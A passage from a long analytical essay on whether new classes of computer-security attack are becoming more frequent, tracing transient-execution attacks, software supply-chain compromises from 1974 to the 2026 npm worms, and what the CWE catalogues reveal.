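The Meltdown branch yielded two more attacks, bringing the total to six. One bypassed memory protection keys, which let a program restrict access to parts of its own memory. The other bypassed a built-in check that a position lies inside a list. It worked on both Intel and AMD processors, although people had assumed AMD's were immune to Meltdown. Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018) reported seven new attacks, but the final version of the paper lists six.

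The researchers tested six other possible Meltdown attacks suggested by gaps in the tree, including one based on division by zero, and none leaked any data. They could not rule out that their experiments had missed something. They still had to test each processor to learn whether an attack suggested by the tree worked on it.

Researchers can map a class this way because its attacks share a sequence of phases, each with a limited number of known options. Processor manuals list the types of fault, and earlier research had identified several predictors. Researchers can go through the combinations one by one or have software do it. Randal describes several tools that generate instruction sequences and check whether a processor leaks data when it runs them.

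#### What the tree missed

The method works only for options that researchers have already thought of. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, May 2019) identified a "hitherto ignored cause of transient execution", the microcode assist, in which the processor hands a difficult case to a small built-in routine. Randal treats this as a different trigger from the faults used in Meltdown. The attack also read data from the store buffer, which holds values on their way to memory and which researchers had not previously explored.

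Load Value Injection feeds false values into the victim's transient execution rather than extracting the victim's data. Other attacks use transient execution to hide malicious software or to strengthen Rowhammer, which corrupts data by disturbing neighbouring memory cells. Because these attacks have other goals, they do not fit naturally into a tree that sorts attacks by how they leak secrets.

### Defences and the attacks that bypassed them

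Canella and colleagues also tested defences and found that most of them, including some already in use, did not stop every variant. On fully patched computers, the fixes blocked Meltdown attacks that crossed into more privileged code, such as the kernel, but several attacks that stayed within one privilege level still worked. Many proposed defences against Spectre protected only the cache, so an attacker could use a different side channel.

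Google's retpoline, an early defence against Spectre, replaces certain jumps with return instructions. It relied on attackers being unable to mislead the processor's separate predictor for returns, but researchers then showed that attackers could. A later attack, Retbleed, worked on some Intel and AMD processors because they sometimes predict returns using the component that retpoline was meant to avoid.

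Another group of proposed defences tried to hide any changes that discarded instructions made to the cache. *Speculative Interference Attacks* (Behnia, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this wasn't enough. Discarded instructions can delay legitimate ones by competing with them for parts of the processor. The delay can change the order in which the legitimate instructions read memory, and that order leaves a trace in the cache. No commercial processor had this type of defence, so the researchers imitated its behaviour on an Intel chip.

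Stronger protections have often slowed programs more. Speculative load hardening, introduced in 2018, changes programs so that a wrong prediction does not expose useful data. Randal reports that the original version slowed programs by 36 per cent. Researchers found leaks in 2021 and proposed a stronger version that slowed programs by 127 per cent. Others found another leak in 2023, and with their fix the slowdown was 165 per cent. The protections that Linux switched on by default in 2018 caused much smaller slowdowns, of 7 to 16 per cent on Intel processors and 3 to 4 per cent on AMD's, but they were also incomplete.

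Some announcements exaggerated how badly the defences had failed. The University of Virginia's *Defenseless* claims that an attack using a cache of decoded instructions "breaks all Spectre defenses". Randal makes the narrower claim that barriers that temporarily stop speculation do not block the attack, but that switching speculation off altogether would eliminate every variant of Spectre. Manufacturers have avoided doing so because they expect it to slow processors down. Randal notes that few researchers have measured this effect, and that those who did found slowdowns similar to those from other defences.

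Meltdown has been easier to fix than Spectre. A processor needs to check permissions before it passes on any data, and Intel built protection against the original attack into its Whiskey Lake processors. *Practical Foundations for Software Spectre Defenses* states that hardware changes can deal efficiently with most transient execution attacks other than Spectre. Manufacturers still have to find all the places where data can leak. The CacheOut attack bypassed separate protections that Intel had added to Whiskey Lake against Fallout and similar attacks.

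Horn's original post listed three variants. By 2023, Randal listed seven types of prediction or other speculation that trigger Spectre and eight ways to trigger Meltdown, as well as attacks that belonged to neither group. One of the later additions, Gather Data Sampling, recovers leftover data from registers that programs share. Randal thought the most promising defences against Spectre delay only risky speculative work, but none yet gave a strong guarantee.

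Canella and colleagues noted that researchers had demonstrated most Spectre attacks only under controlled conditions, because suitable code is hard to find in real programs. The number of published variants is therefore a poor measure of how often criminals used them.

### How new the attacks were

The assumption test is the easiest to apply. Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed that errors during speculative execution did not affect security, because the processor reversed them. Much software also relied on the processor to carry out the software's safety checks faithfully. Spectre and Meltdown showed that both assumptions were wrong.

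Spectre also passes the defence test. Programmers already knew how to protect cryptographic software from timing attacks, but their methods covered only the instructions a program officially runs. Defenders now had to control work that the processor would later discard, which required new processor features and compiler techniques.

Meltdown passes this test only narrowly. Researchers had already designed KAISER, an operating-system change that removes most kernel memory from the address space of ordinary programs. They designed it to hide the kernel's layout, but Lipp and colleagues found that it also largely blocked Meltdown. Operating-system makers had not yet deployed it widely, much as vendors had not deployed control-flow integrity when Shacham published return-oriented programming. The hardware fix is arguably a repair to an existing permission check.

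The precedent test is the hardest to judge. The mechanism was at least 20 years old in 2018 if it is described as "learning secrets from timing", but that description would not have told a processor designer what to fix. Earlier side-channel attacks observed work that the victim did in the normal course of running. In Spectre, the attacker can make the victim speculatively do work that would never occur in a correct run of the program, and then learn from the traces. None of the precursors before 2017 describes that step clearly enough for a defender to act on it, although Percival came close.

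Fogh's post describes much of the mechanism and appeared about five months before the successful attacks became public. It is better treated as the first publication of the class than as evidence that the class was old, so transient execution belongs in the strict count, dated 2017 instead of 2018. Someone who agrees with Randal that the attacks were a small step beyond existing research could reasonably put the class in the middle count.

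Spectre and Meltdown should count as one event in an estimate of how often new attack classes appear. Both extract secrets from discarded work, and a processor that never let such work influence anything measurable would stop both. They also came out of the same research at the same time, so counting them separately would make one burst of discovery look like two independent ones. They could also be counted as two classes, because an attack class, as defined earlier, shares both a mechanism and a kind of defence, and Canella and colleagues stress that the two attacks need different defences.

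The later variants add many entries to the loose count. Of these, Fallout and Load Value Injection have the best claim to being new classes, since each defeated protections that defenders had recently adopted. But both depend on instructions whose results the processor discards, and defenders have responded with further controls on how those instructions execute.

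## Case history: supply-chain compromises

A supply-chain compromise is an attack on something the victim trusts and installs, such as a compiler, an update or a library, or on the account of someone who maintains it. The malicious code arrives as part of a product the victim chose to run, so it may not have to break through the victim's defences. Two Air Force officers described this kind of attack in 1974, decades before it became common.

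*Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) defines a supply-chain attack as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery". This covers a tampered update but not impersonation, in which the attacker leaves the genuine product untouched and gets the victim to install something else under the same or a similar name. The definition above includes both.

### The Multics trap doors

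In March 1972, the US Air Force began a security review of Honeywell's Multics operating system, as Cox recounts in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*. The Air Force wanted to know whether one computer could safely hold both Secret and Top Secret material. Paul Karger and Roger Schell attacked the system and published their findings in June 1974. Their *Thirty Years Later* (2002) reprinted the findings with a commentary.

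An attacker who uses an existing flaw loses access when someone repairs it. Karger and Schell therefore expected professional attackers to plant their own trap doors, hidden entrances now usually called backdoors. They listed several ways to do this. An agent might work as a programmer for the manufacturer, or an outsider might break into the computers where the manufacturer wrote its software. Someone could also intercept an update in the post and alter it, or send customers a fake update on forged stationery.

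They also tested the idea by planting a trap door in the copy of Multics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Honeywell removed it before it could reach other sites. They then slipped a harmless change into the software that Honeywell distributed, and confirmed that it arrived on a computer at the Pentagon. Altering a single instruction would have made the change dangerous. The 1974 report hinted at the change, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

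Karger and Schell estimated that the first trap door in the attack took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. They thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience with Multics could have done the work.

### Thompson's argument about trust

One possible remedy was for customers to rebuild the system from its source code, which the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply. But Karger and Schell pointed out that the compiler used for the rebuilding could also contain a trap door. That trap door could add others to whatever the compiler built, and preserve itself whenever someone rebuilt the compiler.

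Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, put a trap door of this kind into an early version of the operating system. He described it in his Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984).

Thompson argued that inspecting a program's source code cannot establish that the program is safe. A user who reads every line of a login program's source code and finds nothing wrong still depends on the compiler to translate it faithfully. Reading the compiler's source code isn't enough either, because an earlier compiler built that compiler and could have corrupted it. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same applies to other tools that handle programs, and even to the instructions built into a processor, where tampering would be harder to detect.

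Almost nobody can follow that advice literally, so in practice people argue about whom they must trust, and how many. Karger and Schell explain that the highest class in the US government's standard for evaluating secure systems required developers to build new versions from source with a compiler they kept under strict control. This reduces the number of people who could tamper with the result, but customers must still trust those who remain.

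Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers to help him identify it. Karger and Schell recognised it as their report and sent him a copy, and he corrected the citation in a later reprint.

### Tampering with the genuine product

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that organisations use to manage their networks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) attributes the attack on SolarWinds to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), the attackers were inside the company's network from September 2019 and rehearsed by inserting test code into Orion. In February 2020 they began adding a backdoor, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent out in Orion updates.

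Nearly 18,000 customers received a tampered update, but the attackers pursued only a small share of them. The Washington Times (2021) reported that they compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation after detecting an intruder in its own systems in November 2020.

Karger and Schell had described this route, in which an outsider breaks into the manufacturer's computers and alters software before its release. The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, counted seven other events from the previous decade as precedents. In one 2017 attack, Russian military intelligence used Ukrainian accounting software to spread malware called NotPetya. StaySafeOnline's *What Data Center IT Security Pros Must Know About the SolarWinds Vulnerability* gives an estimate of $10 billion for the damage. SolarWinds stood out for its targets and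 for the nine months between the first backdoored code and its discovery.

The XZ Utils backdoor exploited trust in a person. XZ is a free compression library included in many versions of Linux, and one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had long maintained it. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the start of the attack to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other people, probably invented, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project directly, and in February 2024 added a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on some Linux computers without logging in.

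Andres Freund, a software developer who does not consider himself a security researcher, discovered the xz backdoor because remote logins were using too much processor time. In one of his tests, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published the warning on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) and noted that the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux.

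The potential reach was much greater. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis in which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ. The attacker could have entered fewer programs than that, because the backdoor worked only through a particular login service on certain systems.

Cox wrote at the time that the XZ compromise appeared to be the "first serious known supply chain attack on widely used open source software". Whether it was the first depends heavily on what counts as "serious". Karger and Schell's 2002 commentary cites an official warning from August of that year about copies of OpenSSH, a widely used free program for remote logins, that contained hidden malicious code. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) lists XZ alongside two other well-known compromises of open-source projects, event-stream and PyTorch.

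The 1974 list also included a malicious programmer. This attacker was unusually patient, spending more than two years becoming a trusted contributor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such behaviour remains hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic, honest contributor. Freund found that one part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged releases, so reading the public source code would not have revealed all of it. This is a milder form of the problem Thompson described.

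*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports the view of participants at a 2025 government summit that buyers of proprietary software must trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the code and the process that delivers it. SolarWinds was a failure of trust in a vendor, and XZ was a failure of trust in open-source code and its delivery process.

### Worms in package registries

Programmers download ready-made libraries from public collections called package registries. The main ones are npm for the JavaScript language and PyPI for Python. In 2025, attackers began releasing packages that spread by themselves. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes how a poisoned package steals the publishing credentials of a developer who installs it, then uses them to infect every other package that developer can publish.

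Shai-Hulud, which gave this family of worms its name, spread through several hundred npm packages in September 2025, and a second wave followed in November. Developers and security companies discovered both waves by noticing malicious releases in the registry.

A variant called ChainDrop followed in August 2026, after attackers took over accounts linked to popular libraries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Researchers at the security company Aikido found the worm. *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* (TechRadar) and *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) were published on the same day but give very different counts of the infected packages. Two billion is the packages' normal number of monthly installs, so it indicates how far the worm might have spread, not how many computers it infected.

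In September 2026, another worm hit npm and PyPI at the same time. Antipov (2026) notes in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that it activated when someone ran the code normally, rather than during installation. A defence that monitors only installation would therefore miss it.

Other campaigns in 2026 did not depend on a worm. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) covers eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. In November, *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a much larger campaign. The security company SafeDep found one of its components in 375 of the repositories. That component used transactions on the Ethereum blockchain to fetch more code, which is a newer way to deliver familiar malware.

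Code that spreads itself through programmers' tools is older than Shai-Hulud. jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, points to malware from 2009 that attacked Delphi compilers in roughly the way Thompson had described. The registry worms added automatic credential theft and a much faster way to spread. Trent wrote in October 2026 that the pattern had "moved from novel to ordinary" that year.

### Borrowed and invented names

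In February 2021, Alex Birsan published an impersonation attack that he called dependency confusion. Companies often combine public packages with their own private ones. An attacker can register a private package's name in the public registry if nobody else has, and some installers will then fetch the attacker's package instead of the company's. The attack worked against more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal. Willison (2021) called it "a new category of security vulnerability" and noted that Birsan had earned more than $130,000 in rewards for reporting it.

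Someone else tried the attack within a week. The Daily Swig's *Novel supply chain attack detected in the wild* reports that a developer at Qentinel, a software-testing company, noticed on 16 February that its software had failed to build. The build failed because public packages had the same names as Qentinel's private ones. The public packages were empty, so they did no other harm.

But a public vulnerability database had already described the behaviour that Birsan exploited. NVD's *CVE-2018-20225* explains that pip, Python's standard package installer, can choose a public package even when the user wanted a private one, and that an attacker can exploit this if nobody has taken the package's name in the public index. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-20225* (2020) dates the entry to 8 May 2020, nine months before Birsan's post. The entry is marked as disputed, on the grounds that pip was working as intended,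 and Ubuntu gives it "negligible" priority. Birsan's main contribution was to show how many large companies were exposed.

#### Names that a language model made up

Language models that write code sometimes call for packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a package under one of these names and wait for people to install it because a model suggested it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The security company Socket called it "a new class of supply chain attacks" in an April 2025 headline.

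The best argument for Socket's description is that the mistake has a new cause, a model inventing a package name. In typosquatting, an older attack, the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package, which defenders can search for because it resembles the real name. An invented name may not resemble any real package, and a model can suggest the same one to many people.

The attacker still does almost the same thing, however, registering a name that people will request by mistake. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) treats slopsquatting as a variant of package confusion, which it dates to more than a decade before models wrote code. *AgentGuard* (2026) traces package confusion to the registration of misleading domain names and mobile app names.

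*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the two problems overlap. Raj and Sahu gave 300 prompts to coding models that run on a user's own computer, and 76 per cent of runs contained no invented package names. Half of the names they flagged in the other runs already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Lookalikes aren't necessarily malicious, but in those cases the model had confused similar names much as a person might.

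The detector first checks whether a package exists, then evaluates its name and registry record. The second check would also help against typosquatting. Invented package names therefore look like an old form of impersonation that exploits a new source of mistakes, although that source could make the attack much more common.

### Why it took so long to become common

Karger and Schell's report preceded the OpenSSH case by 28 years, SolarWinds by 46 and the first npm worm by 51. The effort the attack required cannot explain the delay, since the first trap door took 18 hours.

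The delay may be shorter than it appears, because the known cases are unlikely to include the first real one. Successful backdoors are hard to find, and Karger and Schell complained that managers of penetrated systems rarely let anyone publish the details.

Changes in how people build software explain more. LWN's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security (Queue)* quotes Cox as writing that software reuse was "only a lofty goal" for decades and became real in the past 10 or 20 years. An engineer at Qentinel told The Daily Swig that for one small web project he had written about 100 lines himself and imported more than ten libraries. Each library can depend on others, and the user has to trust all their maintainers. In 1974, an attacker who corrupted Multics could reach only the organisations that ran it. Dependency confusion fits this explanation, because attackers tried it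 within days once companies were widely exposed and the method was public.

The available counts also point to a large rise in frequency. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) notes that a 2020 classification of supply-chain attacks drew on 174 malicious packages. By 2026, the security company Sonatype had recorded more than 1.2 million such packages across four registries. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a research sample and the second is a running total that can include packages nobody installed. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) also cites industry reports of a sustained rise.

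The evidence on cost is weaker. NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in damage shows how expensive the worst cases can be, but many incidents have no published estimate. Freund caught the XZ backdoor before it could do widespread damage. It is therefore safer to say that supply-chain attacks have become more frequent and can now reach more victims than that the typical one has become more costly.

### One new class, in 1974

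The table grades the techniques in this history. SolarWinds and XZ do not have their own rows because they were new incidents in which attackers used methods on the 1974 list.

| Step | No published precedent | Defeats an assumption | Needs a new kind of defence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or faking trusted software, 1974 | Probably passes | Passes | Passes | Strict |
| Thompson's compiler, 1984 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Loose |
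| Dependency confusion, 2021 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Loose |
| Self-spreading packages, 2025 | Fails | Doubtful | Fails | Loose |
| Invented package names, 2025 | Fails | Doubtful | Fails | Loose |

The 1974 work disproved the assumption that software from a legitimate manufacturer contains only what the manufacturer intended. Fixing flaws in the finished system could not restore that assurance, so defenders needed controls over how people build and deliver software. Whether the work passes the precedent test is less certain, because someone may have published the idea earlier.

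Dependency confusion fails the precedent test because the 2020 database entry was specific enough for a company to act on. It fails the defence test because companies could protect themselves by configuring their installers to fetch private packages only from a private source. Thompson's version also has a clear precedent in the report he credited.

Separating impersonation of a supplier from tampering with its software would probably add a second entry for 1974 and none for the years since, because Karger and Schell's forged stationery was already a form of impersonation. The two could be counted separately because checking that a supplier's software is unaltered does not help a customer who has chosen the wrong supplier. Typosquatting would add another name to the loose count, and poisoned training data arguably extends the old class to a new target.

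#### Known but not prepared for

Despite decades of warning, defenders tended to discover these attacks through side effects. An odd error exposed the Pentagon trap door, a failed build exposed the copied Qentinel names, and slow logins exposed the XZ backdoor. FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor only after becoming a victim. Companies such as Aikido now monitor the registries, which helped with ChainDrop, but the eight packages in Arghire's article accumulated downloads for three years.

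Some defenders had also weakened their own protection. StaySafeOnline reports that SolarWinds had advised customers to exempt its update process from malware checks. In December 2020, the month the SolarWinds attack became public, GAO reported that none of 23 civilian federal agencies had fully adopted the basic practices for managing supply-chain risk.

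## What catalogues of flaws show

Catalogues of flaws list the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure, and they cover far more of them than three case histories can. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which contains the injection entry, had 956 weaknesses in October 2026. MITRE adds entries for many reasons, but seldom because of a recent discovery, so counting new entries is not a reliable way to find out how often new classes of attack appear.

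### The categories of 1994

Researchers were sorting flaws long before CWE existed. In 1976 a project called RISOS divided operating system flaws into seven categories. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) reviewed this and other early schemes in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, then built their own from 50 documented flaws. They classified each flaw by how it arose, when it entered the system and where it was, and divided accidental flaws into six categories.

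These categories still cover the most commonly reported flaws. The table groups the entries in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) by category.

| Category in 1994 | Entries from 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to validate input | 10 | Cross-site scripting, SQL injection |
| Failure to check identity or authority | 6 | Missing authorization, cross-site request forgery |
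| Exceeding a limit | 6 | Buffer overflows, unlimited use of resources |
| Gap between protected areas | 1 | Exposure of sensitive information |
| Bad timing, or two names for one object | 1 | Use of memory after the program has released it |
| Other logic error | 1 | Use of an empty memory reference |

Some of these placements are debatable, and any flaw would fit the last category. Even so, 22 of the 25 entries fall into three categories that researchers had defined by 1994.

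The scheme by Landwehr and colleagues also had room for attacks that nobody had yet invented. Spectre fits its category for covert timing channels, though that category is too general to count as a precedent. Supply-chain tampering fits too, because the scheme covered trap doors planted during development. The scheme doesn't cover code reuse, because it classifies only flaws, and code reuse is a way of using them. A scheme like this can therefore stay complete for decades while new classes of attack appear.

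### How MITRE builds its catalogue

In 1999 MITRE launched CVE, a public list of individual vulnerabilities in particular products. According to MITRE's *History*, its staff later grouped more than 1,500 of these vulnerabilities into 290 types in a 2005 draft. That draft led to the first release of CWE in 2006. The same year, Jericho suggested that CWE might be the best available list of vulnerability classes. Jericho's own list of the traditional classes gave ten examples and ended with "etc."

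CWE has four main levels of detail, called pillar, class, base and variant. For example, mishandling the limits of a memory buffer is a class, writing outside the buffer is a base and overflowing a buffer on the stack is a variant. MITRE's "class" is only a level of detail, so it doesn't correspond to an attack class as defined here. The base level comes closer. According to MITRE's *CWE-1420*, a base entry is detailed enough to suggest specific ways to detect and prevent the weakness.

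Anyone can propose an entry through a form. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2025), proposals then go into a public repository, where others can comment on them during development. A proposal can describe something engineers have known about for years.

Many entries do not describe anything an attacker does. MITRE lists "Excessive Code Complexity" and "Insufficient Technical Documentation" as weaknesses because they make other mistakes more likely. Other entries have few or no recent examples. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports that 571 different weaknesses appeared in a year's vulnerability records, about 60 per cent of the catalogue at the time.

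### The same flaws every year

Each year MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, scoring each by how often it causes reported vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are on average. MITRE drew the 2025 list from 39,080 vulnerability records. Cross-site scripting came first, followed by SQL injection and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another site where the visitor is logged in.

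CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* on 11 December 2025. MITRE had not published a 2026 edition by late November 2026.

The top of the list changes slowly. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) identifies 15 weaknesses that appeared in every list from 2019 to 2023. Eleven of them were still on the 2025 list. One of the four that dropped out was the general entry for mishandling a memory buffer, and three narrower entries for kinds of buffer overflow joined the list in 2025.

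This stability is good evidence that most reported flaws belong to old types. It is much weaker evidence about how many new types appear, because a new type usually starts with too few reports to reach the top 25. A high rank also does not mean that attackers use a flaw. Cross-site request forgery ranked third, although none of its vulnerabilities were on CISA's list of those known to have been exploited. Operating-system command injection ranked ninth, with 20 vulnerabilities on the list.

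### What a new entry means

CWE has grown unevenly. It had 658 weaknesses in version 1.9 (MITRE, *Differences between Version 1.8.1 and Version 1.9*) and 808 in September 2019 (MITRE, 2019). The total rose to 927 by version 4.8, in 2022 (MITRE, *Differences between Version 4.7 and Version 4.8*), and to 956 in version 5.0, released in October 2026 (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). The catalogue therefore grew by about 40 weaknesses a year between 2019 and 2022, and by about seven a year after that.

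New entries fell in 2022 because MITRE had earlier been adding a backlog of hardware weaknesses, which it first allowed into the catalogue in 2020, and not because attackers had become less inventive. One release in December 2020 added 20 hardware weaknesses and six software weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2020).

More recent additions are few enough to examine individually. MITRE's *News & Events* (2024) describes six new weaknesses in that year's releases. MITRE added four more in 2025, none in April 2026 and 16 in October 2026. The table sorts the ten from 2024 and 2025 and one from October 2026, a hardware weakness called simulation/synthesis mismatch.

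| Reason for the addition | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Newly discovered | Transient execution in general | 1 |
| Newly split | Three narrower forms of transient execution | 3 |
| Long known but unlisted | Relying on HTTP instead of HTTPS; exposing unfinished results of encryption; failing to report that hardware did not carry out an operation; building a chip that behaves differently from its simulation | 4 |
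| Old mistake in a generative AI system | Failing to check a model's output; letting a model confuse users' input with developers' instructions; choosing unsafe settings for a model | 3 |

The clearest case of a long-known weakness is using HTTP, which sends web traffic unencrypted. HTTPS, the encrypted version, dates from the 1990s, but MITRE didn't list the failure to use it until April 2025. UC San Diego's *Putting a Name to a Face* (2025) describes the entry on unfinished encryption results as a new one for "a common weakness". MITRE credits the people who worked on the simulation entry with filling a "coverage gap". The entry on unreported operations is a less certain case, but it also describes an ordinary design mistake.

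The AI entries are harder to classify as new or old. The systems are new, but failing to check output and choosing unsafe settings are old mistakes, and MITRE defines injection in general as confusing input with instructions. Whether the attacks that exploit these weaknesses form new classes is a separate question.

Only one of the 11 additions records a newly discovered class of attack, and researchers had published that class years earlier. Counting every addition in this sample as a new class would overestimate the number of new classes about tenfold. But the sample is small and leaves out 15 of the 16 weaknesses from October 2026.

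### Six years late

CWE-1420, the general entry for transient execution, shows how far the catalogue can lag behind research. MITRE published it on 29 February 2024, about six years and two months after the January 2018 disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown. The lag is six months longer if the class dates from Fogh's post in July 2017.

Editing took up little of the six-year delay. Scott Constable of Intel submitted the entry in September 2023, and MITRE published it five months later, after specialists from AMD, Arm and other companies had contributed to it.

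The lag is shorter if measured to an earlier entry, MITRE's *CWE-1342*, which covers secrets that remain inside a processor after transient execution. CVELogic's *CWE-1342*, a copy of the entry with its history, shows that a hardware security company submitted it in September 2021, three years and eight months after the disclosure. A note reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1342* assigns Spectre to another entry, on attackers who influence a processor's predictions. But any dedicated hardware entry would have lagged by at least two years, because MITRE's catalogue did not cover hardware weaknesses until 2020.

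According to a maintenance note on CWE-1342, specialists were reviewing the catalogue's coverage of transient execution as of version 4.9 (October 2022), and the entry might change significantly in the next version. MITRE published the four new entries five versions later, in 4.14.

A historian working only from CWE would therefore put the discovery of transient execution attacks in the wrong year, and might count them several times because the catalogue now has at least six entries for what is arguably one class. CWE-1420, which covers these attacks, is also placed under a general entry about moving resources incorrectly between protected areas, so a historian who counted only the general entries would miss the discovery.

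The lag for transient execution may be unusually long because MITRE first had to extend the catalogue to hardware, which a new software weakness would not require. The HTTP entry shows that lags can be much longer when a weakness is so familiar that nobody bothers to propose it.

### Counting attackers' behaviour

A new technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour, is better evidence of a new class of attack than a new CWE entry, because ATT&CK's editors consider defences when deciding whether a behaviour needs its own entry.

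The date a technique enters a catalogue is poor evidence of when someone invented it. MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013, so its entry for supply-chain compromise came at least 39 years after Karger and Schell's report on the subject.

Splitting categories also affects the counts. In 2020 MITRE introduced sub-techniques to its ATT&CK catalogue and moved many existing techniques under broader headings. The number of top-level techniques fell, although attackers' behaviour had not changed. Counts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, and a new sub-technique may only describe in more detail behaviour that was already listed.

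### Changes that come from the counting

MITRE's yearly rankings can change a great deal without any change in attacks. In 2024 only three weaknesses kept their position from the year before. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) attributes many of the moves to a new method. MITRE's staff had previously corrected many doubtful labels themselves. That year MITRE asked the organisations that publish vulnerability records to review the labels, but they re-examined only 27 per cent of the records.

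Many records from the first half of 2024 had no label, because analysts at the US government's vulnerability database had not assigned one. The number of records labelled as writes outside a buffer fell by more than 2,000. MITRE thought the missing labels might explain such falls, but could not tell whether they had affected the order of its list.

MITRE changed its method again in 2025. It had previously converted detailed labels into a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, so a specific flaw counted towards a more general entry. In 2025 it used the labels as supplied, and counted 219 vulnerabilities for poor management of privileges. The old method would have counted 633 in the same data, probably enough to keep that weakness in the top 25.

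The change also made some old flaws look new. Three kinds of buffer overflow entered the 2025 list at positions 11, 14 and 16, with no rank for the previous year. Buffer overflows are among the oldest flaws in computing, and earlier lists had counted these three under broader headings.

#### How finely the labels divide flaws

As with injection, the number of attack classes depends on the level of detail. CWE has at least 15 entries for path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open a file outside the folder it should use. The entries differ mainly in the characters the attacker types. Each could be a new technique under a loose definition, but the same kind of defence stops them all.

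Entries can disappear for equally artificial reasons. In October 2026 MITRE retired the entries for three weaknesses, including insecure temporary files and sessions that stay open too long, although both mistakes remain possible.

More detailed labels also make flaws look more varied. *The Evolving CVE Landscape*, a Cyentia study sponsored by the security company F5, found that the number of different CWE weaknesses in a typical month's disclosures rose from 20 to more than 130 over a decade. Some of those weaknesses may be new, but people now report far more vulnerabilities each month, and a larger sample will include more rare types even if the range stays the same. The CWE catalogue has also gained entries, and the organisations that publish vulnerability records have become more willing to label them.

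#### What researchers look for

The number of reports also depends on which flaws researchers look for. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (Christey and Martin, 2007) found that cross-site request forgery accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported in 2006. Specialists who tested websites for clients were finding it regularly, so Christey and Martin concluded that other researchers were not looking for it, and predicted that reports would increase significantly once they did. By 2025 cross-site request forgery ranked third on MITRE's list, although the attack was at least 19 years old.

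A known type of attack can also make up a larger share of reports when it becomes popular with attackers. Remote file inclusion, in which a website loads and runs code from an address the attacker supplies, rose from 0.1 per cent of reports in 2001 to 13.1 per cent in 2006. Christey and Martin linked the increase to criminals who used the technique to take over web servers. It was already in the 2001 data, so its growth reflected wider use rather than a new class of attack.

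A truly new type of vulnerability is likely to start out in the catch-all category. Christey and Martin explained that the CVE team named a type only after seeing enough reports to notice it. The team then searched older records for keywords, but early descriptions varied so much that the team probably missed some of the first cases. About 15 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the study fit none of the 37 named types, and reports of about another 10 per cent were too vague to classify.

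If new types of flaw had been appearing faster than the team could name them, the share of flaws that fitted no type should have grown. It was 16.7 per cent in 2001 and 14.4 per cent in 2006, with no steady trend between. This is only weak evidence against a rapid increase in new types, because the team sometimes reclassified old records and had left many others unsorted. Christey and Martin did see a rise in new vulnerability classes over the period, but they were counting types of flaw, not types of attack, and several of their examples, such as integer overflows, often lead to an ordinary buffer overflow.

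## What attacks in use and newly found flaws show

Catalogues list flaws whether or not anyone exploits them, so Google's yearly reviews of zero-days are better evidence of what attackers do. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. Finding one usually takes skill or money, so a new class of attack is more likely to turn up among zero-days than among everyday break-ins. Even so, almost all the methods described in the reviews are familiar.

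### What Google counted

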